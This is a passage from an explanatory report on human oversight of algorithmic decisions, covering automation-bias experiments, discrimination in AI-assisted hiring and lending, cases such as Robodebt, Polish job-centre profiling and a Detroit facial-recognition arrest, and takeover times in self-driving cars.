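Some of the clearest evidence of automation bias comes from radiologists. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast scans. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product, but the researchers had invented the product and chosen its ratings. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

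*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the scans right when the suggestion was wrong. Comparing this with their score when the suggestion was right may exaggerate the harm somewhat, because right suggestions could have helped them. With no suggestion at all, they might have scored less than 80%.

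A smaller and more recent experiment did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked a false alarm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

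The two experiments gave different results on whether long experience is enough protection against an AI system's errors. Thirty readings per group are too few to settle the question. The tasks also differed, and an experienced reader may find it easier to dismiss a mark on a normal blood vessel than to choose between neighbouring points on a rating scale.

In both experiments the AI pointed to something, but an AI can also mislead people by missing something, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report on a newer study in the journal *Radiology*. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze on the images less often and for less time in these cases.

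The eye tracking suggests that telling people to be more sceptical of an AI system may not be enough to correct automation bias. The radiologists were less ready to disagree with the AI, and they also collected less evidence, which made them less able to judge whether it was right. Such an instruction might have been enough if they had looked just as hard and then deferred to the AI. In the benefits office, an official who skims the unflagged claims has no specific reason to doubt any of them, even if she is sceptical of the software.

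### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased system

Reviewers mostly made the opposite mistake in a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment, which involved 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany.

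The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how many to send back to the lender.

The researchers then trained software to predict how applicants would perform. The "fair" system used their age, education, income and interview score. The "generic" system also used their gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

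Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group of 460 professionals decided alone, a second group of 474 saw the fair system's grades for each applicant, and a third group of 477 saw the generic system's grades. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate, and told the fair group that it would not.

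#### Good advice that few people took

When a system graded one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Ignoring the advice made their average results worse. These results are measured in points repaid on a loan of 100 for lending and in sums solved for hiring.

| | Professionals alone | Professionals with AI | The AI's own picks |
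|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, generic system | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair system | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, generic system | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair system | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

Professionals who decided alone did no better than chance at choosing applicants, and having AI did not improve their results. The software's advantage over them may be exaggerated, because it was trained on the same 528 applicants it assessed. Still, people whose own choices were no better than chance had little reason to overrule it.

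#### What changed for gender

Without AI, professionals choosing between a man and an otherwise similar woman chose the woman about 54% of the time, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred men.

With the fair system, the preference for women disappeared. The generic system pushed choices towards men, but the researchers' two publications differ on how far. Their conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the bias against men became a bias against women. In the longer report's detailed analysis, that reversal appears only among male professionals, while across all participants men were at less of a disadvantage than before.

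On the longer report's figures, a system that discriminated by gender could look like an improvement, because its bias toward men partly offset the professionals' preference for women. An employer who checked only the share of women hired might miss both biases, even though individual applicants would still have gained or lost because of their gender.

#### What changed for nationality

The generic system made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The fair system, which ignored nationality, made little difference, and German professionals who used it still favoured Germans. Removing a characteristic from the software does not stop reviewers from acting on it if they can see it on the screen.

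#### The warning that made no difference

Professionals followed the generic system just as often as the fair one and rated it as equally fair. They did so although the researchers had told them about the generic system's most important limit, that it could lead to discrimination. This raises doubts about Article 14 of the AI Act, which relies on overseers who understand a system's limits.

Participants did not know how much the software had influenced them. Those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed its recommendations than those who said they had not. An agency will therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they think for themselves.

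Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which fits the low rate of agreement. But the advice still made their decisions more discriminatory, so a reviewer who rejects most of a system's advice can still pass on its bias.

### Using advice that fits one's own views

A reviewer can also trust a system about some people and not others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" in a 2023 article on public sector decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues list that article among several on people's tendency to rely on AI more when it supports what they already believe.

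Suppose the benefits official suspects seasonal workers of cheating but trusts office workers. In signal detection terms, she applies a different threshold to each group. She reviews flags on seasonal workers as the reluctant reviewer in the first table would, and flags on office workers as the ready one would. If each group has 500 flags, 25 of them wrong, she leaves about 16 seasonal workers wrongly flagged but only 5 office workers. She still catches about 29 of the 50 wrong flags, almost as many as the official who treats everyone alike, so her catch rate would not reveal the problem unless somebody broke it down by group.

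The Joint Research Centre's evidence for this pattern is weaker than its researchers' conclusion suggests. They write that professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences and followed the generic one more when it agreed with them. But in the researchers' analysis, personal preferences influenced choices about as much without AI as with it. This suggests that people brought their usual biases to the task, but does not show that they used the software's advice selectively. The result is mildly reassuring, because some researchers had feared that even a fair system might help biased people discriminate more precisely.

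### Do people and AI do better together?

Gaube and colleagues describe three things that oversight might achieve, in order of difficulty: a person can take over when the system fails, a person can detect the system's errors, or the person and the system can perform better together than either could alone, which is called synergy.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people working with AI to people alone and AI alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

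The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding its advice improved on both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as is usual in agencies that rely on human review.

In one set of experiments in the analysis, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in photographs, with and without an AI that was 73% accurate at each task. People alone judged 55% of the hotel reviews correctly. With the AI they reached 69%, still below the AI's own 73%. For birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the software. In signal detection terms, people had a high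 *d′* when identifying birds, but they had little basis for telling when the AI was wrong about a hotel review.

The relevant result depends on how an agency makes decisions now. An office whose officials decide claims unaided can expect better decisions on average if it gives them good software. The loss of 0.54 is more relevant to an office that already has software more accurate than its officials and wants to know whether adding a human reviewer would improve the results.

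Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers, nearly all absent from the earlier one. They found a similar pattern, in which people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

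The newer figures warrant some caution because AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The loss of 0.35 is based on only 171 results, because few experiments measured how well the AI performed alone. Still, the results of two largely separate sets of experiments agree, so the shortfall is unlikely to be limited to older software.

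Both analyses measure average performance, and most accuracy scores count a wrongful suspension and an unrecovered overpayment as equally bad, so neither analysis shows that human review is a mistake. The official in the opening example lowers accuracy, so her review would count as a failure of synergy, but a claimant has good reason to want her involved.

### Do the usual remedies work?

A measure meant to help reviewers catch errors can improve their ability to judge the system's outputs, or it can change only how readily they overrule the system. An average accuracy score often doesn't show which has happened. If reviewers come to trust a good system more, they overturn fewer correct outputs and their accuracy rises, although they may catch fewer errors than before.

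#### Explanations

Explanations are meant to let reviewers check the system's reasoning. In the 2024 meta-analysis, experiments with explanations showed no significant advantage over those without. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory, because experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways. The larger improvements could also have come from people trusting good advice more, without catching any more bad advice.

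Walter describes a 2022 online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, in which participants received advice from a biased algorithm. A simple explanation of how the algorithm worked helped more of them notice the bias, but it did not improve their decisions on average. Noticing that advice is wrong is a different skill from working out the right answer. For example, an official may see that a fraud flag rests on an odd income figure and still not know what the claimant earned.

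#### Showing the system's uncertainty

If software reports a confidence score, the reviewer can concentrate on the doubtful cases. The EDPS recommends such scores, partly in response to the mammography study, but the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference when people could see the AI's confidence.

A confidence score can help only if it tends to be lower when the software is wrong. A system that wrongly matches two people's tax records may give the match the highest possible score, which would draw the official's attention away from the error. The finding covers many kinds of task and display, so a well-designed score might still help in a particular office, but the office would have to measure whether it does.

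#### Training

The EDPS and experts quoted by AuntMinnie also recommend teaching people about automation bias. None of the experiments above measured the effect of such training. The closest evidence is that experience helped in both studies that compared readers by seniority. Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as inexperienced ones to rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion. But they had spent years learning to read scans, which is very different from taking a short course on bias.

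In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a brief warning that the generic system could discriminate had no effect. The warning did not tell people which grades to correct or by how much, and in interviews afterwards, professionals asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. Training officials to recognise a specific fault, such as wrong income figures for seasonal workers, is more likely to improve their judgement.

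#### Deciding before seeing the output

Requiring reviewers to record their own answer first makes them examine the case before the software can influence them. The eye-tracking results give good reason for this remedy, because readers who relied on the AI looked less carefully. But it has the least evidence of the remedies discussed here, and the 2024 meta-analysis did not compare experiments by whether the person or the AI judged first.

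The aneurysm experiment gives a reason for doubt. Its inexperienced readers were able to dismiss most of the false alarms when they read the scans without AI, but usually did not when they saw the AI's marks on the same scans. A reader who had just written down her own answer might defend it better, but she might also give it up as soon as the AI disagreed. The agency would also lose much of the time the software was supposed to save, because somebody would have to judge every case from scratch.

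#### Feedback and a division of labour

Giving reviewers feedback on their decisions has better support. In the experiment Walter describes, telling participants how their past decisions had turned out improved both their decisions and their ability to spot the algorithm's bias. He expects feedback to work best where the task, software and reviewers stay much the same. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

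An official often never learns whether she was right. A claimant whose payment she wrongly stopped may not appeal, and an overpayment she let through may go unnoticed. Feedback based only on appeals would make her look more accurate than she is. An agency can find some of the errors that appeals miss by giving her test cases whose correct answers it already knows.

Another approach is for an agency to give the reviewer and the system the parts of a decision that each does better, instead of asking both to make the same decision. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate tasks in advance, and their average gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and with better results than either the person or the system achieved alone. This finding is also exploratory, but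 the logic is sound. Software can compare 10,000 declared incomes with tax records faster than any official, and an official can phone a claimant to ask why two figures differ.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

Experiments usually contain far more errors than real work, because researchers need enough errors to measure. In the mammography study, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of scans with and without cancer, partly to study how such a high rate of cancer affects radiologists. In ordinary screening, only a few women in a thousand have cancer. People who see a wrong output every few minutes may stay more alert than people who see one a month, or they may learn to distrust a system that deserves more trust.

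Participants also tend to have only the information that the researchers give them. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about applicants that the generic system used. They could not call a former employer or ask an applicant a question, so they had little to add except their own preferences. Somebody had to look into Catherine Taylor's background check to discover that it was false. An experiment that rules out such enquiries will underestimate what reviewers can do when they are free to make them. According to Walter, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people in a real service overruled many erroneous recommendations.

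Office conditions can also make review worse than it is in the laboratory. Participants in an experiment can override the software without facing a backlog, a manager who dislikes delays or a claimant waiting on the phone. Experiments seldom last long enough to show whether reviewers lose skills they no longer practise, and Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not cover such effects.

The scan-reading experiments cannot show whether fluent, confident text from a language model makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that it may, because such text can convey more certainty than the content deserves, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly. An official who sees only a red flag on a benefit claim has to find the reasons herself, whereas a well-written paragraph on why the claimant is probably lying gives her reasons to agree, and she may have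 to check every sentence against the file to find the false one.

An agency has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they overturn, using its own software under its usual working conditions. It cannot assume that its staff will match a catch rate from a published experiment, such as 60%.

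## How workload, authority and incentives shape review

Suppose a benefits office gets 1,200 fraud flags a week and has four officials to review them, each with 30 hours for the task. That leaves six minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, because the official has to read the file and phone the claimant, the four can check only 360 flags, or 30%. They can do that and accept the rest unchecked, or they can glance at all 1,200. More skilled officials would not change this much, because managers set the time available per flag when they decided how many officials to assign and how many claims the software should flag.

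Managers also determine how much work it takes to disagree with the software. Suppose an approval takes five minutes and an override takes 20, because the official must write a justification. An official with a weekly target then has a reason to approve doubtful flags, even if nobody tells her to.

The social psychologist Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that relying on the system becomes rational for staff under such conditions. In his research, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. If he is right, an office that measures only speed could record an improvement while its reviewers were getting worse at catching mistakes.

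### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They propose four conditions a person needs to meet to do that.

| Condition | What the person needs | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does or what follows from it | A stop button that does nothing, or a split second in which to press it |
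| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it | Exhaustion, time pressure, automation bias |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an available action and carry it out | Exhaustion, or work so dull that attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | The will to reduce the risk, with due weight for other interests | A conflicting role, or reluctance to justify an override |

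In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

In the Basque Country, judges and police use a tool called EPV-R that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. They had the authority to disagree with its scores, but many reportedly lacked the training to interpret them and were unsure how much weight to give them.

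In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Accident investigators found that Uber's design did too little to ensure that she kept watching the road. The case is an example of failed self-control if a normal person could not have stayed attentive. If the driver could have stayed attentive but chose not to, she lacked fitting intentions instead.

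Fear of a manager is also hard to place among the four conditions. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so an official who can override a flag but expects a reprimand for it still has causal power. Her failure to act then looks like a problem with her intentions, though her employer caused it. The EDPS deals with this more directly by describing the third condition as agency and saying that operators have it only if they do not fear consequences for overriding the system.

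### Robodebt's targets and its arithmetic

The EDPS uses Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, as its example of unfitting intentions. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy. In the EDPS's view, staff had, at least in theory, the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but management had given them a different goal.

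That explanation leaves out how the scheme calculated debts. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office usually held a figure for the whole year. If the person did not supply payslips, the scheme spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Her average would be A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000 over her 13 fortnights on benefits. She would owe nothing, but she would have to find old payslips to prove it.

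An average does not show what someone earned in a particular fortnight, so it could not establish a debt. The government conceded this in the Federal Court in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a former claimant. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

A conscientious official who followed the department's method would therefore have confirmed the woman's debt. Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the Royal Commission that she had raised it with senior managers in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two years afterwards. She meant well and understood the problem, but she had no power to change the method. Lower targets might have given staff time to ask employers for payslips, which would have prevented many false debts, but only the department's leaders could have stopped the averaging.

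### Why Polish officials rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different kinds of help. An official interviewed each person and matched the answers to fixed options, such as a list of 22 main obstacles to returning to work. The software then calculated a score from 24 pieces of data. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, about two thirds of people went into the middle group, which got most of the help. Around 30% went into a group for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, write that profiling deprived people of a right of appeal, which made the official's check more important.

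Officials could reject the software's choice, but early figures show that they did so in just under 1% of cases, and later research still found a rate below 4%. They mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. They had to give reasons only when they rejected the software's choice. The EDPS adds that they had too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

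The low override rate probably does not mean the system was good. In an official evaluation, 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless for their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much, does not explain why many of these officials accepted output they did not trust.

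The override rate also leaves out cases in which some officials chose answers during the interview that would put the job seeker in the group the official wanted. This required no written justification, and the records would show that the official agreed with the software. The practice may have helped some job seekers, but it also hid the system's faults from anyone who relied on the override figures.

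In many job centres the software effectively decided, while in others its result was only part of a broader assessment. Since they all used the same software under the same law, much of the difference must have come from the offices. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, similarly argues that research on oversight had concentrated on the limits of human thinking rather than on the context in which people work. It identifies four kinds of influence on front-line staff: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

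### From a face match to an arrest

In October 2018 a camera in a Detroit shop recorded a man stealing watches. The Michigan state police ran a still from the recording through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Robert Williams. They warned in their report that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

A Detroit detective put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the recording but had not been in the shop during the theft. She picked Williams, and a magistrate approved a warrant. In January 2020 police arrested Williams, who was innocent, outside his home in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

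Several people could have stopped this arrest, but their checks were not independent. The software searches for faces that resemble the one in the image. A witness who compares the result with the same image will probably see the resemblance too, even if they show different men, so the line-up added very little evidence. Asking where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have tested the match against evidence the software had not used.

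The warning on the report did not prevent the arrest either, possibly because officers overrate such matches. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Detroit's police chief has admitted that his department's system was wrong 96% of the time. If that figure is right, an officer who tripled the true rate of about 4% would still expect most matches to be wrong, so the same degree of overconfidence would not be enough to explain the Detroit case. The detective also had a witness's identification, which probably looked like separate confirmation.

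Green calls the Williams case the first known wrongful arrest based on facial recognition in the United States. Reporters at the *Washington Post* had counted at least eight by January 2025, and others have come to light since. Any count is a minimum, because suspects may never learn that police used facial recognition. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest people on a face match alone, or put a matched person in a line-up without other evidence against them. This rule is more useful than telling detectives to be careful, because it makes them look for evidence that does not come from the match.

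### The moral crumple zone

After the Williams case became public, representatives of all three companies behind the Detroit system blamed the police investigation. The police chief did too, and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may take the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

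The detective is an imperfect example, because he could have looked for other evidence, and Green accepts that the investigation was poor. But Green holds the police chief and the suppliers more responsible, because the detective did not choose software known to be less accurate on Black faces or decide to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The official with six minutes per flag is a clearer case. If she approves a wrong flag and a claimant loses their home, an inquiry can record a human error and send her for training, but leave the six-minute limit in place for the next official.

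Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this view, an overseer who lacks one of these is not responsible for the harm, whatever her job description says. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people see their own position similarly. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt they had known less and contributed less to the crash than those who had one. An organisation that puts someone in such a position may get neither a useful check nor a person who feels answerable for the result.

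The EDPS recommends that organisations respond to a failure by examining the whole arrangement, including how many alerts the operator had to handle and whether the procedures helped her. They need not excuse a reviewer who had time and information but did not bother to look.

### Where reviewers helped, and where they may not have

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide whether reports of child abuse or neglect need an investigation. Software gives them a risk score based on public records. A fault once caused it to show some wrong scores, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova to compare the screeners' decisions with the correct scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the software when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

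Polish officials also had to justify their overrides, so paperwork does not always stop people from disagreeing. One likely difference is the information each group had. The Allegheny screeners heard what the caller said about the child, which the score did not include, and a wrong score could conflict with it. Polish officials saw a result that the software had calculated, using a hidden formula, from answers they had just entered.

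The Allegheny result may not extend to other kinds of error. A technical fault produces scores that look odd given the facts of a case. But if a system consistently overrates the risk in poor families because public agencies hold more records about them, its scores may look normal to screeners who have seen the same records for years.

Green cites studies from several parts of the United States in which judges often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased the number of people in jail. Judges were also often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

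As with the bail simulation, the first finding does not prove that the judges were wrong, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The racial difference is harder to defend. Defendants with equal scores may differ in relevant ways that the score leaves out, but there is no obvious reason why those differences should so often count against Black defendants.

Incentives may explain part of the judges' behaviour. A judge who releases someone against a tool's advice can expect public criticism if that person commits a violent crime, but if she jails someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody sees the mistake. A risk score doesn't change these incentives, though a cautious judge can cite it to defend her decision when it recommends detention. The screeners in Allegheny had better information than the Polish officials, but judges usually have plenty of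 information too, so access to the facts is not enough by itself to ensure good review.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green, of the University of Michigan, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions based "solely" on automation. The others emphasise human discretion or call for meaningful oversight. He argues that all 41 share two flaws.

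Green's first criticism is that people cannot do what oversight policies ask of them. Policies for meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers who are free to override the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that people who can override often do so in the wrong cases, that explanations can increase trust in bad advice, and that software changes what people pay attention to without their noticing. In simulated sentencing decisions, for example, a risk score made participants give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

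The second flaw follows from the first. If review does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and helps the government adopt it. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult the COMPAS risk score when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because he would have received the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and then it has to be good enough to do so. Requiring judges to use their discretion did not show whether COMPAS met either condition.

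He finds the same convenience in how governments describe their systems. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics attacked it, the service called it merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

The claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad. Green himself mentions the Allegheny result as an exception, and much of his evidence comes from experiments that, as the previous section explained, leave out information that real reviewers have. Overrides that reduce accuracy may also prevent more harm than they cause. His second claim is harder to test. He shows that governments cite human review when they defend weak systems, but not how many of those systems they would have abandoned without it. His criticism of *Loomis* is still correct, because the court had no evidence that judges could correct the score's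 faults.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how green their products are. They point out that in engineering, a control loop carries information to a person and instructions back to the machine. An official who receives a fraud flag is usually at the end of a process, and her decisions don't go back to correct the software. They also note that liability rules the European Commission proposed and later withdrew would have excluded systems in which a person played a role. This would have given suppliers a reason to advertise a human in the loop without specifying what that person did.

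The paper proposes a useful test for claims that a decision system has a human in the loop, which is to ask what effect that person has and what evidence there is for it. But the paper presents an argument rather than new data, and a better phrase would not give a reviewer more time.

### Institutional oversight or better-designed review?

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which a government agency must justify a system before using it. He does not want to remove people and let software decide. The agency first asks whether the use is so objectionable that no amount of accuracy or review could make it acceptable. Green would put police facial recognition in this category. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision requires.

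| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |

Where the table lists people as "mainly" deciding, the algorithm may take part only if rigorous research shows that it helps. In the benefits office, good software could do most of the comparison of two income figures because it needs little discretion, but deciding whether a claimant lied or made an honest mistake needs a lot of discretion.

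Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants people and software to work together must also show evidence that people can oversee the software and that using it improves decisions. The agency must then publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

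Other researchers think better-designed review can work. Sterz and colleagues list many ways to strengthen their four conditions, including training with real system errors and sending reviewers only selected cases. They also describe a method in which software proposes a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a known minimum probability. The software decides if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. For some tasks, limiting the person's choices this way makes the combined decisions of person and software more accurate. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a stimulating job with some autonomy can help overseers stay attentive and motivated.

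Green accepts that some improvement is possible and calls its extent an open question. He doubts that it will be enough, partly because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Bainbridge described this problem in a 1983 paper on industrial automation and called the monitor's task impossible. The objection is strongest when reviewers have only the data the software used. It is weaker in a case like Allegheny, where the screener had only to notice that a score did not fit what the caller had said, which did not require predicting better than the software in general.

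Green also argues that even perfect review would make unjust systems more acceptable. If a reviewer caught every false face match, it would be harder to argue that police should not scan crowds at all. That is true, but public approval could have the same effect, and a council's vote might give a bad system more legitimacy than an official's signature would.

The two approaches are more compatible than this dispute suggests, because Green's evidence requirement gives agencies a reason to design review well and measure it. The EDPS combines them. It wants organisations to give reviewers time, training and decent working conditions, and it presents Johann Laux's proposal for "institutionalised distrust", which assumes that overseers may be biased or self-interested. Laux would require organisations to justify their systems in writing, as Green proposes, and also to rotate people in supervisory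 roles and let affected people go to court.

Poland's experience supports the demand for publication. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained them after a court case. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the system could use. The government then scrapped the system, which had stayed in use through four years of overrides by the officials who met job seekers every day.

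But parliament had passed the law that introduced profiling, so a vote is a weak check if the people voting do not know how the system works. Robodebt had a similar problem. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income did not fit the law, but the proposal ministers approved in 2015 left out this advice. A written justification from the same department could have left it out too. If the department had also had to publish its method, outside lawyers could have asked what legal basis it had for treating an average as a debt. The benefits office with 1,200 flags a week would have to publish its staffing as well, and explain how an official can check a claim in six minutes.

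## Oversight where public safety depends on speed

Six minutes is little time for an official to review a fraud flag, but a person supervising a moving car may have less than six seconds between the first sign of danger and the harm. For her intervention to help, she has to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out early enough for the car to react.

At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres a second. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, the car travels about 69 metres before she brakes, and hard braking on a dry road adds about 14 more. She would need the warning at least 83 metres before the obstacle. Software that starts to brake half a second after detecting the same obstacle can stop the car in about 21 metres.

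A driver who has been doing something else could plausibly need five seconds to take over from an automated car. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to respond to a non-urgent request to take over. People respond faster in an emergency, but a driver who grabs the wheel quickly may not understand why she needs to.

A driver has no time to approve or veto the software's decisions. She can help only by acting when it fails to, so she must already be watching the road. The EDPS warns against relying on the system to alert her in time. Software often fails to detect situations it cannot handle, and even when it registers high uncertainty, it may have no mechanism for handing over control.

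### Why the person gets the hardest moments

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why this arrangement works badly even with conscientious people. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to a person, including every situation they did not foresee. She therefore does nothing for long periods and then has to deal with the rarest and most difficult events.

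She is also badly prepared for them. Skills fade without practice, and a person who has not been controlling a process lacks an up-to-date picture of it. Bainbridge noted that operators in process plants often came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A driver who looks up from her phone has a second or two to do the same. Resolving to pay attention is not enough, because even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about people who monitor AI.

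The problem gets worse as the system improves. A driver whose car makes a mistake once a year won't stay as alert or as practised as one whose car makes a mistake every ten minutes. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show what happens without that investment. The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down unexpectedly, and pilots who had received too little training and information about it struggled to override it. That lack of preparation explains more than overreliance on automation, one of the causes the EDPS cites, because the pilots were trying to override the software.

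### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed how Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crossing, and the car was travelling at about 70 km/h.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
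| 5.2 to 2.7 seconds | The software switched between "vehicle" and "other" and did not predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 2.6 seconds | It classified her as a bicycle |
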